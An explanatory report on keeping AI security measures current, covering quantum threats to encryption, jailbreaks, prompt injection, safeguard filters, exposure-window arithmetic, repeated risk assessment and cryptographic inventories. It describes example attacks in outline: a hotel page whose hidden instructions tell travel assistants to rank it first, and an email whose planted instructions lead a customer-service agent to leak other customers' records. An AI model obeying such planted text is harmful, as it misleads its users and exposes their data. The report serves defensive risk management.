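# Keeping AI security measures current: risk assessment, new encryption and defences against new attacks

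## What protects an AI system and why the protection goes out of date

An AI system consists of a trained model and the computers, programs and network connections people use to reach it. Three kinds of measure protect it. Cryptography keeps data secret and proves where it came from. Defences against manipulated inputs are meant to stop people from steering the model into behaviour its operator has ruled out. Ordinary software security keeps intruders out of the machines. All three weaken over time even if nobody changes them, because attackers find new methods, computers improve and mathematics advances. How quickly they weaken and how much work it takes to update them vary widely.

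### What there is to protect

Five things in an AI system are worth an attacker's trouble:

- Model weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. Whoever copies them has the model, and can run it without the operator's safeguards.
- Training data may include private records, licensed text or costly collections of expert answers.
- User conversations contain whatever people type, from medical worries to unreleased code.
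- Credentials are the passwords and access keys with which staff and programs log in. A stolen one often opens the way to everything else on this list.
- The model's behaviour is a target too. An attacker can leave every file in place and still get the model to do something harmful.

In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) separates attacks that exploit the statistical nature of a model from those that resemble traditional cyberattacks, such as a break-in at the platform where the model runs. Attacking the model itself may require only the ability to send it queries. Some attacks extract information about the weights or the training data from the model's answers, and NIST warns that they can work even if cryptography kept the data secret throughout training.

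One security measure can't replace another. An encrypted connection carries a manipulated input as easily as any other message, and even the best input filter can't stop a thief who has logged in with an administrator's password.

### Encryption, key establishment and signatures

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble data. The usual algorithm is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. An AI company might encrypt its model weights with AES-256, so that someone who steals the disk cannot read them without the key. Sharing the key is difficult because both sides need it before they can exchange encrypted messages.

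Public-key cryptography avoids this problem by giving each party two keys, a public one that anybody may know and a private one that the owner keeps secret. Only the private key can decrypt what the public key has encrypted. A hospital that sends records to an AI company for training can encrypt them with a new AES key, encrypt that key with the company's public key, and send both over an open network.

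In key establishment, two parties agree on a secret key over an open network. This happens each time a browser connects to a chatbot's website. In the classic method, Diffie–Hellman, both sides know a number $g$. The browser picks a secret $a$ and sends $g^a$; the server picks a secret $b$ and sends $g^b$. (Both keep only the remainder after division by a large prime.) The browser raises $g^b$ to the power $a$, the server raises $g^a$ to the power $b$, and both get $g^{ab}$. An eavesdropper sees $g^a$ and $g^b$ and would have to work out $a$ or $b$ from them. Both sides then derive a key from $g^{ab}$ and use it to encrypt the conversation with AES.

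A digital signature proves who issued a file or message and that nobody has changed it. The issuer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A developer signs each new version of the weights, and every server checks the signature before loading the file; otherwise an intruder could replace the model with an altered one. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists code signing among the common uses of cryptography, along with TLS (the protocol behind the browser's padlock), remote login and certificates.

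Public-key algorithms depend on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in reverse. An RSA public key contains a number $N$, the product of two secret primes $p$ and $q$, and anyone who recovers the primes can compute the private key. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the key's owner chooses a secret number $k$, adds together $k$ copies of a fixed point $G$ on a curve, and publishes the result, $kG$. An attacker has to find $k$. People trust both methods because decades of attempts to find a shortcut have failed, although no one has proved that none exists.

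### What Shor's and Grover's algorithms do

In 1994 Peter Shor found a shortcut for quantum computers, machines that calculate with quantum states, called qubits, instead of ordinary bits. Shor's algorithm gets at the factors of $N$ indirectly, *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) explains, through a problem called order finding. Take some number $a$ and look at the remainders that its powers leave after division by $N$. They repeat in a cycle. The order $r$ is the smallest power for which the remainder is 1. If $r$ is even, then

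$$a^r - 1 = (a^{r/2} - 1)(a^{r/2} + 1)$$

is a multiple of $N$, and with a little luck each bracket shares a factor with $N$. (Without luck, one tries another $a$.)

With $N = 15$ and $a = 7$, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, so $r = 4$ and $a^{r/2} = 49$. The brackets $a^{r/2} - 1$ and $a^{r/2} + 1$ are then 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. For a 2048-bit $N$, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to step through. The quantum part of the algorithm finds $r$, and ordinary arithmetic then gives the factors. A version of the method recovers $k$ from $kG$. The work grows only polynomially with key length, so longer RSA or elliptic-curve keys add little protection.

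These algorithms are still safe from Shor's algorithm because no quantum computer is large enough to run it against them, but estimates of the size needed keep falling. *Brace for impact* (2025) traces the estimates for breaking RSA-2048 from about 20 million error-prone qubits running for eight hours to below one million, and then towards 100,000. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, October 2026) puts the requirement at about 23,000 qubits running for 3.14 days. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits with built-in resistance to one of the two main types of error. The same design would break a 256-bit elliptic curve in an hour with at most 30,000 qubits.

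The number of qubits needed to break encryption differs on other hardware. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates that a better-understood kind of superconducting machine would need about half a million qubits to break a 256-bit elliptic curve. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that machines built from single atoms would need roughly 19,000 to 26,000 qubits for the curve and 67,000 to 102,000 for RSA-2048.

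None of this hardware exists yet. The cat-qubit figure for RSA assumes that a qubit can go about a hundred years without one type of error, far longer than anyone has measured. If it goes only an hour, the number of qubits needed roughly doubles to 45,000. Nearly everyone who produced the figure works for Alice & Bob, a company that develops cat qubits. Still, Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the number of qubits the attack needs, multiplied by the days it takes, has fallen about a hundred-thousandfold in fifteen years, partly because of better algorithms and error correction. Nobody can say firmly when the attack will become possible, and NIST reports expectations that range from 2030 to more than thirty years away.

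Symmetric encryption is much less vulnerable to quantum computers. The relevant quantum method, Grover's algorithm, searches $N$ possible keys in about $\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{N}$ steps, or about $2^{64}$ steps for the $2^{128}$ keys of AES-128. But the cryptography engineer Valsorda explains in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* that these steps have to run one after another. As a result, dividing a Grover search among $2^{16}$ quantum computers cuts each one's work by a factor of only $2^8$, compared with $2^{16}$ for an ordinary search divided among as many ordinary computers, because the number of Grover steps depends on the square root of the number of keys each machine searches.

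Valsorda assumes the attacker can run quantum circuits without interruption for ten years, at a million operations a second. Breaking one AES-128 key would then take about 140 trillion circuits working in parallel. The number of circuits rises in proportion to the number of possible keys, so AES-256 would need at least $2^{128}$ times as many, a factor with 39 digits. This wide margin depends on AES having no weakness of its own. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack, found with an AI model, on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. The attack affects no system in use, but researchers are clearly still studying AES.

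### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and filters

A jailbreak is a user's input that makes a model give help it should refuse. Suppose an operator tells a homework helper to give hints but never the finished answer. A pupil who asks outright for the answer gets a hint, but another pupil uses a jailbreak to get the answer by presenting the request as a scene in a play. If the same trick works for nearly every mathematics exercise, it is a universal jailbreak for that domain.

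In prompt injection, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, plants instructions in material that the model reads so that it acts against its user or operator. For example, a hotel might hide a line on its website instructing AI assistants to rank it first. If a travel assistant comparing hotels complies, its user gets bad advice and may never learn why. The attack can work because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, with no hard boundary between them.

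Developers train models to resist both, but changing what a model has learned is expensive, and anyone who gets past that training meets no second barrier. Many operators therefore add a safeguard classifier, or filter, which is a separate and usually much smaller model that screens inputs and outputs and blocks harmful ones. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter in commercial use. For the homework helper, a filter would check each reply before the pupil sees it and block any that contains a full solution. It can fail by letting a solution through or by blocking a harmless hint.

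### How each measure ages

Cryptography rarely fails. When it does, the cause is either better hardware, such as a quantum computer that can run Shor's algorithm, or better mathematics. Better mathematics exposed the weaknesses in widely used cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December, although those weaknesses had always been there. A serious break affects every system that uses the algorithm, even those that are well maintained.

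Replacement is slow even when a successor is ready. The successor to RSA and elliptic curves is post-quantum cryptography, public-key algorithms designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. They run on ordinary hardware, but browsers, servers, security chips and business partners all have to change, and often both ends of a connection must do so before either benefits. The US National Security Agency's guidance page *Post-Quantum Cryptography* likens the job to replacing every lock in a city that is still operating. The agency requires new commercial products for US national security systems to support the new algorithms by 2027, and wants the older systems gone by 2030. How long the job takes depends partly on crypto-agility, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines as the capabilities needed to replace algorithms while preserving security and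 keeping operations running.

Waiting until encryption is broken to replace it is a poor plan for data that must stay secret for years, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and read it once the key establishment can be broken. This practice is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". A chatbot conversation from this year may still be sensitive in fifteen years. Replacing the algorithm later protects new conversations but not the ones already recorded.

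Input defences fail far more often. A filter learns from examples and has trouble with whatever they left out, and new variants of harmful requests appear within days. Ming and colleagues describe two kinds of gap. In the first, a familiar harmful request arrives in an unfamiliar form, such as role-play, classical Chinese or mathematical symbols. In the second, the wording is ordinary but the harm is new to the filter. For example, a bank noticed that requests for help with gambling were getting through.

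A deeper reason is that, according to NIST, developers adopt most of these defences because they appear to work in practice, without any proof that they will hold. NIST's report contrasts this with cryptography, but it overstates the difference, since RSA has no such proof either. However, cryptographers have spent decades attacking RSA in public, while a filter may not face a serious attacker until the day it is released.

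However, an operator can fix a filter quickly by retraining it on examples of the new attack and deploying the new version, without anyone else having to change anything. Ming and colleagues report that a largely automated process takes 16 to 24 hours per new threat, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand.

A programming error in one version of one software component lets an intruder in, and the supplier issues a patch that closes only that hole. The security engineer Bruce Schneier (2000) wrote in *Crypto-Gram* that any real network has dozens or hundreds of such flaws open at once, with some closing while others appear. The software around an AI model has the same problem, so it needs patching for as long as it runs.

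### The exposure window

One measurement applies to all three. The exposure window is the time from when an attack becomes usable until the repair is running everywhere. It has four parts:

$$W = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{repair}} + t_{\text{roll out}}$$

$W$ starts when an attacker has a working method, which may be well before the defender knows of it. Schneier used the phrase "window of exposure" for much the same period, and observed that the danger changes from one phase of it to the next. The danger may be small while only a few people know of the flaw, jumps when someone publishes an automatic tool, and shrinks as people install the patch. $W$ measures only how long the window stays open, not how many people can exploit the flaw during that time.

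Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a new attack on a filter appears every 30 days and the operator needs 10 days from its first use to finish the repair. The system is then exposed a third of the time. If the operator cuts the 10 days to 1, the share falls to a thirtieth. In general, if a new attack appears every $T$ days and is repaired $W$ days after its first use, the system is exposed for a share $W/T$ of the time, as long as $W$ is shorter than $T$. If attacks appear every 30 days but each repair takes 45, the system is always exposed, with an average of one and a half holes open.

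Real attacks arrive at irregular intervals. If they arrive at random, one every $T$ days on average, some windows overlap and the exposed share becomes $1 - e^{-W/T}$. For the operator above, this is 28% with the 10-day repair and about 3% with the 1-day repair, close to the results of the simple division. The two methods no longer agree closely when there are many components. Ten programs that each have a new flaw about every 30 days together have one about every 3 days. A 10-day repair then leaves at least one hole open 96% of the time, and even a 1-day repair leaves one open 28% of the time.

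Splitting the window into its parts also shows where faster work would shorten it most. If the 10 days consist of 5 to detect the attack, 1 to decide, 2 to make the repair and 2 to roll it out, halving the detection time saves two and a half days, compared with one day for halving the repair time.

In software, the last step, getting a fix onto devices, often takes the longest. *Aftershock* (2026) tracked security fixes from Linux, the operating system core that Android is built on, to Google's Pixel phones. Among the flaws whose fixes reached the phones, the median delay was 181 days after the fix entered the main Linux code, or 149.5 days after the flaw was publicly disclosed. During that time anyone, including attackers, could read the fix.

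## Repeating the risk assessment

A risk assessment is a written judgement of what could go wrong with a system, how likely that is, how much harm it would do and what the organisation will do about it. An assessment written before launch covers the attacks known at the time. If nobody updates it, the first two parts of the exposure window, detecting and deciding, can last for months.

### One cycle, step by step

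The usual method in the United States comes from Ross's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which NIST publishes as SP 800-30. Its first revision replaced a 2002 text, and NIST (2012) introduced it as a supplement to wider guidance on managing risk across an organisation. The guide divides the work into preparing, conducting and maintaining the assessment. It predates chatbots built on large language models, but the method still works for them because it doesn't depend on the kind of attack.

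In a hypothetical example, a retailer rents a language model from a supplier and uses it as a customer-service agent. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues small refunds.

The first step is to list the assets. The retailer has customer records, past conversations, the credentials the agent uses to log in to the order database, and the agent's power to pay out money. Model weights belong on the supplier's list. The encryption that protects these assets needs a separate inventory.

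The next step is to list the attackers and their abilities. Ross's guide rates an attacker by its capability, its intent and how specifically it targets the organisation. Anyone who can send an email can attack this agent, so the list starts with fraudsters of modest skill. It also includes criminal groups, which might want the whole customer database, and dishonest employees, who already have passwords.

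It is easy to underrate what such people can do with help from AI models. Anthropic studied malicious accounts it had identified up to March 2026 and matched their behaviour to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems kept by the US research organisation MITRE. It counted 13,873 actions and 482 different techniques. These figures cover many accounts, and only ones that Anthropic caught, so they don't show what a single attacker could do. They are still a reason to keep an attack on the list even if it seems to need a specialist.

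The third step is to list attack paths, the chains of events that lead from an attacker to an asset. One path for the retailer begins with an email containing planted instructions. The agent reads it, looks up other customers' records and includes them in its reply. Writing out the whole path helps because the retailer can stop the attack by blocking any one step. Even if it can't prevent the model from following a planted instruction, it may be able to prevent the agent from opening records unrelated to the email.

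Then the retailer estimates likelihood and loss for each path. Ross's guide separates the chance that somebody attempts an attack from the chance that an attempt causes harm. Suppose the retailer estimates a 40% chance of a serious attempt in any quarter and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying them gives a 2% chance of a leak per quarter. The retailer also estimates that a leak would cost $2 million in notifications, legal claims and lost customers.

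The fifth step is to choose measures. The retailer can reduce a risk, insure against it, drop the feature that creates it, or accept it. It needs to know what each measure would cost and how much of the risk it would remove.

Finally, the retailer records the remaining risk in a risk register. The entry for the email path gives the 2% and the $2 million, the reasons for both figures, the measures in place and the events that would prompt a new assessment. It also names one owner, perhaps the head of customer service, who has accepted the risk and has the authority to spend money on it. In *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft revision of NIST guidance, Witte (2026) recommends using such registers to build the risk profile of the whole enterprise, so that the people who set budgets also learn of dangers known to the technical staff.

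### Where the attack lists stand

The assessor can start from the attacks in NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), which sorts them by the stage of a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It suits the second and third steps because the assessor can use it to work from what a person can reach to the attacks that such access allows. The March 2025 edition is the latest final one, but NIST (2026) published a draft successor, SP 2400-102, on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. The draft concentrates on agents, so the retailer should read it now, even though the wording may change.

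MITRE's ATLAS, a more practical list, catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, together with countermeasures and case studies. Since 2025 each technique has had a maturity level based on how good the evidence for it is. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the lowest level, "feasible", as a technique that has worked in a research or academic setting. An assessor can use these levels to estimate likelihood, giving a higher figure to a technique that criminals already use than to one that has worked only in a laboratory.

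An agent is also an ordinary program with a login, so the retailer needs ATT&CK as well. The two catalogues now overlap, because version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October, adds techniques that target AI or use it (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). According to a Japanese news report (三村, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開*, 2026), the additions include prompt injection and data theft through AI agents. These two techniques together make up the retailer's email path.

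Two other NIST projects should eventually turn such lists into instructions, but neither is finished. The first, the Cyber AI Profile, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) came out as a preliminary draft in December 2025, and the trade publication ExecutiveGov reported that a fuller public draft would follow in 2026. NIST held three working sessions on the profile in April and May, but in mid-November NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

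The second project is a set of control overlays, each a selection from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, adapted to one kind of system. NIST plans five, covering language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. It originally aimed to publish the first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In early December 2026, the newest overlay document on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was an annotated outline from January covering predictive AI. The retailer therefore has no official overlay for its agent and must choose controls from the general catalogue itself.

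(Anyone searching for these documents should know that NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI". An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to change the term. Documents from before that date keep their old names.)

### Why a yearly review is too slow

Suppose one new attack that matters to the retailer appears each month. With a yearly review, the retailer considers each attack an average of six months after it appears, and at a typical moment has six left to consider. With a quarterly review, the average delay is six weeks, and one or two attacks are left to consider.

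A new attack plausibly appears every month. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that one phase of a joint project with industry added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. According to the security company Vectra AI, in *MITRE ATLAS explained*, the number of techniques rose from 66 to 84 between October and November 2025. These counts partly reflect how much work the cataloguers did, because a batch of new entries can include attacks that specialists have known about for a year. NIST updates its taxonomy less often. It issued editions in January 2024 and March 2025, and the next draft took another twenty months, so an assessor who relies on the taxonomy alone will learn of many attacks late.

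There is also a theoretical reason to keep looking. Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails on an AI system can withstand every adversarial prompt. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement. Adding a guardrail against a newly discovered prompt leaves the set finite, so the result still applies.

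The theorem means that no review can be the last, but it doesn't determine how often to review, because an attack prompt that exists may still take years to find. NIST's account of the proof recommends that defenders have their own attack teams search constantly, update defences continually, and prepare to recover quickly from successful attacks. The aim is to make finding new attacks take more resources than attackers have.

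### Reviews set off by events

The retailer can shorten the wait without repeating the whole assessment every month. It keeps a scheduled full review and adds short reviews after particular events, rechecking only the entries that each event affects.

| Event | How the retailer learns of it | What it reopens |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Supplier's release notes | Every path on which the model is supposed to refuse something |
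| New tool for the agent | The retailer's own approval process | Paths that end at whatever the tool can reach |
| Published attack | ATLAS releases, research papers, supplier's notices | The likelihood of every path that the attack fits |
| Advisory on an algorithm | Standards bodies and national cybersecurity agencies | Every system that uses the algorithm, according to the cryptographic inventory |
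| Breach at a supplier | Notice under the contract, or the news | Credentials and data that the supplier held |

The retailer should run new attack tests on each new model version, even if the supplier describes it as safer, because results from the old version may not carry over. Where the supplier allows it, the retailer should also set the agent to use a specific model version. Otherwise the model can change without the retailer noticing.

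New tools are easy to approve without much scrutiny because each looks like a small convenience. Suppose the agent could at first reply only to the customer who wrote to it, and the retailer now lets it email any address. The model is as easy to fool as before, but with the new tool, a planted instruction can make the agent send records to a stranger.

Outside events can matter as much as changes to one's own system. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. MITRE matched the attack behaviour to techniques in ATLAS and looked for chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on. Even if the retailer doesn't run OpenClaw, its own agent may have the same chokepoint, in which case a single measure there may block several attack paths.

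Event reviews work only if somebody receives the news and has a deadline. The retailer might give one named person two working days to decide whether a published attack fits any path in the register. Most attacks will not fit, and a one-line note is enough for those.

Scheduled reviews are still necessary because some changes happen without any event that would prompt a reassessment. For example, the customer database may grow until a leak would cost twice the old estimate, or the owner of a risk may leave the company and nobody takes over the entry in the risk register. A yearly review is a reasonable way to find such changes.

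### What a new attack does to the figures

The retailer's original estimate gives an expected loss, the probability multiplied by the cost, of

$$0.02 \times \$2{,}000{,}000 = \$40{,}000 \text{ per quarter.}$$

The retailer considered restricting the agent to the records of the customer it is answering and having staff handle everything else. The extra staff time would cost $50,000 per quarter. Even if the restriction stopped every leak, it would save only $40,000, so the retailer rejected it.

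Then someone publishes an injection technique that works against agents of this type. The retailer now puts the chance of an attempt at 75% and the chance of success at 20%, which makes 15% per quarter. The expected loss becomes

$$0.15 \times \$2{,}000{,}000 = \$300{,}000 \text{ per quarter.}$$

The same restriction is now worth its cost, and it doesn't have to prevent every leak. It breaks even if it cuts the chance of a leak by a sixth, from 15% to 12.5%.

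If the retailer waits for a yearly review that is six months away, the delay costs it $500,000 on average, which is two quarters at $300,000 each minus the $100,000 that the restriction would have cost. This assumes that the restriction stops all leaks. If the attack appeared just after a review, the retailer would run the higher risk for a full year, with a 48% chance of at least one leak, compared with 8% at the old rate.

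Many organisations would miss the change because they record risks on a five-by-five matrix. One side shows likelihood, the other shows loss, and each cell has a colour from green to red. Ross's guide contains a grid of this kind, with likelihood scored from 0 to 100:

| Likelihood | Very low loss | Low loss | Moderate loss | High loss | Very high loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (96–100) | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
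| High (80–95) | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Moderate (21–79) | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Low (5–20) | Very low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Very low (0–4) | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

Suppose the retailer reads the scores as percentages and rates a $2 million loss as high. The leak falls in the bottom row at 2% and one row higher at 15%, but its risk is rated low in both. The expected loss has grown seven and a half times without changing the colour, so a manager who looks only at the colours has no reason to buy the restriction. A matrix is useful for a first sorting of a long list, but the register should keep the figures next to the colour.

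The figures are uncertain. Suppose the retailer bases its 2% estimate on five years, or twenty quarters, without a leak. If the true chance were 14% per quarter, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no leaks in that time. Five years without a leak therefore can't firmly rule out 14%, and they are even weaker evidence about an attack that didn't exist then. The $2 million estimate depends on how many records leak and how regulators and customers react, which the retailer can only guess from other companies' experience.

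It helps to write down ranges and check whether the decision changes within them. After the new attack, the retailer might believe that the chance is between 5% and 30% and the loss between $500,000 and $5 million. The expected loss is then between $25,000 and $1.5 million per quarter. Although that range is wide, a restriction that stops all leaks is worth its cost across most of it, except where both the chance and the loss are near their minimums.

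The earlier decision was much closer. A perfect restriction breaks even at a 2.5% chance of a leak, and the estimate was 2%. Nobody can estimate that chance to within half a percentage point, so the retailer had less reason to reject the restriction than its arithmetic suggested. In an expected-loss calculation, one $2 million leak also counts the same as fifty losses of $40,000. A small company that couldn't survive the $2 million leak should be willing to pay more to prevent it than the formula implies.

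### RAND's security levels for model weights

Expected loss is a poor guide to the risk of model weight theft, because the developer can't get stolen weights back and nobody can reliably price what a hostile government might do with them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, offers another approach, in which the developer decides which attackers it must be able to stop and takes the measures that match. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level can probably stop.

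| Level | Attacker | Resources RAND assumes for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
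| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The measures become much more demanding from one level to the next. Ordinary good practice meets much of what the lowest levels require. At the middle levels, a developer has to move all copies of the weights onto a few closely guarded systems and reduce the number of employees who can access them. RAND judged that SL5 could not be achieved at the time and would require help from national security agencies. It also listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware, and a developer reaches a level only if it can stop that level's attackers from using any of them.

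When repeating the assessment, a developer can use the levels to ask whether the model has become valuable enough to attract a stronger class of attacker, and whether the attackers in a given class have become stronger. The second question has become pressing since 2024, because RAND's table measures attackers partly by how many skilled people they employ. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes attackers who use AI agent tools to carry out intrusions at machine speed. If such tools do the work of several specialists, a gang of three may belong in RAND's row for a team of ten. The table doesn't include a way to convert AI tools into an equivalent number of specialists, so the developer has to judge this afresh at each review.

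The levels cover only the theft of model weights. A developer at SL4 could still run a chatbot that leaks customer records. The retailer holds no weights, so it can do little more with the levels than ask which one its supplier claims to meet.

### What laws and voluntary codes require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. They must be protected against attacks, including poisoned training data and manipulated inputs. A related article requires providers to manage risk continuously, with regular, systematic reviews. Neither article specifies how many months apart the reviews should be. An agent that answers questions about parcels would not normally count as high-risk.

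The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A provider should check the consolidated text of the Act for the date that applies to it.

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Their providers must run adversarial tests on them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models and their physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

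Article 55 gives no timetable for reassessment either, but the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice does. Companies sign the code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply. A signatory must reassess its safety framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. For its most capable models, it must update its report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, with exceptions, for instance if the model hasn't changed. It also runs lighter tests at trigger points that it sets in advance, such as an amount of training compute. If there is a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, the signatory has five days to make an initial report.

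US bank examiners have their own guidance. OCC (2026), a framework from the federal regulator of national banks, covers AI in customer service as well as lending and payments, and includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. If the retailer in the example were a bank, an examiner could ask to see its register.

The frontier laboratories set their own intervals, which have changed between versions of their policies. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models for dangerous capabilities at every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 used a fourfold increase or six months. Version 3, from February 2026, instead promises a report on the risks of the company's models every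 three to six months.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties risk assessments mainly to events. A new frontier model triggers an assessment, as does a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. OpenAI reviews the framework itself at least once a year.

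## Listing the cryptography in use and ranking what to replace first

An advisory about a weak algorithm is useful only to an organisation that knows where it uses the algorithm. A cryptographic inventory lists those places. Compiling one takes work because developers seldom choose cryptography themselves, and it usually comes with a web server, a programming library or a chip.

### Finding the cryptography

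Suppose an AI company trains its own model and runs it in two data centres. To list its cryptography, it can start with a network scan. A scanning program connects to every server and records which algorithms the server accepts, or it watches traffic and records which ones the two ends agree on. Scans often find servers that the staff had forgotten. Scans don't cover files on disk or signatures on software, and watching traffic also misses any old algorithm that a server still accepts but nobody used that day.

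A code scan searches the company's own programs for calls to cryptographic libraries. A dependency scan identifies the outside packages those programs use, and the packages that those packages use in turn. Neither works on products whose source code the company does not have. Both can also miss which algorithm is used, because a program often just calls a library to open a secure connection, and the settings on each server determine the algorithm.

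Certificates are the easiest source for this list. A certificate is a signed file that ties a public key to a name, such as a website's. It has fixed fields for the algorithm and key length, so the company can export a whole certificate store to a spreadsheet. But many keys have no certificate, including most keys that administrators use to log in to servers and most keys that encrypt other keys.

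For chips, cloud services and closed software, the company has to ask the supplier. A useful questionnaire covers which algorithms and key lengths the product uses, whether customers can change them after delivery, and when a post-quantum version will arrive. The answers depend on the accuracy of the supplier's own inventory, and the next release may make them wrong. Encryption Consulting, which sells this kind of work, lists seven methods of finding the cryptography in use and warns that each misses some that the others find.

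Automated tools could help with only three of the nine facts that US federal agencies report about each cryptographic system, according to *Strategy for Migrating to Automated Post-Quantum Cryptography Discovery and Inventory Tools* (2024) from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Someone who knows the data has to supply the rest, including how long the data must stay secret, which matters a great deal when ranking what to replace first.

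The company should keep the results in a cryptographic bill of materials, a machine-readable list with one entry for each use. The Secure Controls Framework's *How do I inventory my cryptographic assets?* recommends recording the algorithm, key length, purpose and sensitivity of the data. The entry for the link between the data centres might give elliptic-curve key establishment, 256 bits, the name and version of the library, "model weights, secret for three years", and the network team as owner. If someone finds a flaw in that curve, the company can query the list for every affected system. The list will omit anything the scans and questionnaires missed, and it will go out of date unless the company updates it with every software release.

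An inventory entry can be accurate and still omit a weakness. *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (Ryan, 2026) describes hundreds of keys whose private halves contained far too many zero bits. Ryan could factor them quickly, and traced many to a bug in old versions of CompleteFTP, a file-transfer program. An inventory would have listed them as ordinary RSA keys, so the company should record which software generated each key.

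The list should also record how each program uses RSA, because two entries that both read "RSA-2048" can carry different risks. In September 2026 researchers published a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes the attack as practical against 1,024-bit keys and reports that it lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses. The attack concerns "textbook" RSA, according to Ferreira (2026) in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*. Textbook RSA omits the padding that ordinary signatures add to a message before the calculation.

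### Where an AI service depends on public-key cryptography

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* lists web connections, remote login, code signing, firmware updates and operating system start-up among the uses of elliptic curves. An AI service has all of these uses and some of its own. The table shows typical arrangements, which differ between products.

| Place | Does it depend on public-key cryptography? | What a break would give an attacker |
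|---|---|---|
| User connections | Yes, for key establishment and for the certificate that identifies the server | Recorded conversations, and the ability to pose as the company's server |
| Transfers of weights between sites | Usually, for key establishment and login | The whole model, from one recording |
| Stored weights | Only if a public key encrypts the AES key | The weights, if the attacker has a copy of the encrypted file |
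| Signatures on model files | Yes | The ability to pass off an altered model as genuine |
| Links between accelerators | Often, if the link has encryption at all: the chips agree on AES keys at start-up | Weights and user data, for someone who can tap the link |
| Hardware attestation | Yes, each chip signs with a private key of its own | The ability to pass off a tampered machine as a trustworthy one |
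| Firmware signatures | Yes | Control of a machine from below its operating system |
| Agents' credentials | Signed tokens and remote-login keys usually do; random access keys do not | The ability to log in as any agent |

Two companies that both encrypt their stored weights with AES-256 can face different risks from quantum computers, depending on how they protect the AES key. Because that key must also be stored, a company normally encrypts it with a second key, which is called wrapping. If the second key is also an AES-256 key, the stored file doesn't depend on public-key cryptography, and a thief with a quantum computer is no better off than one without.

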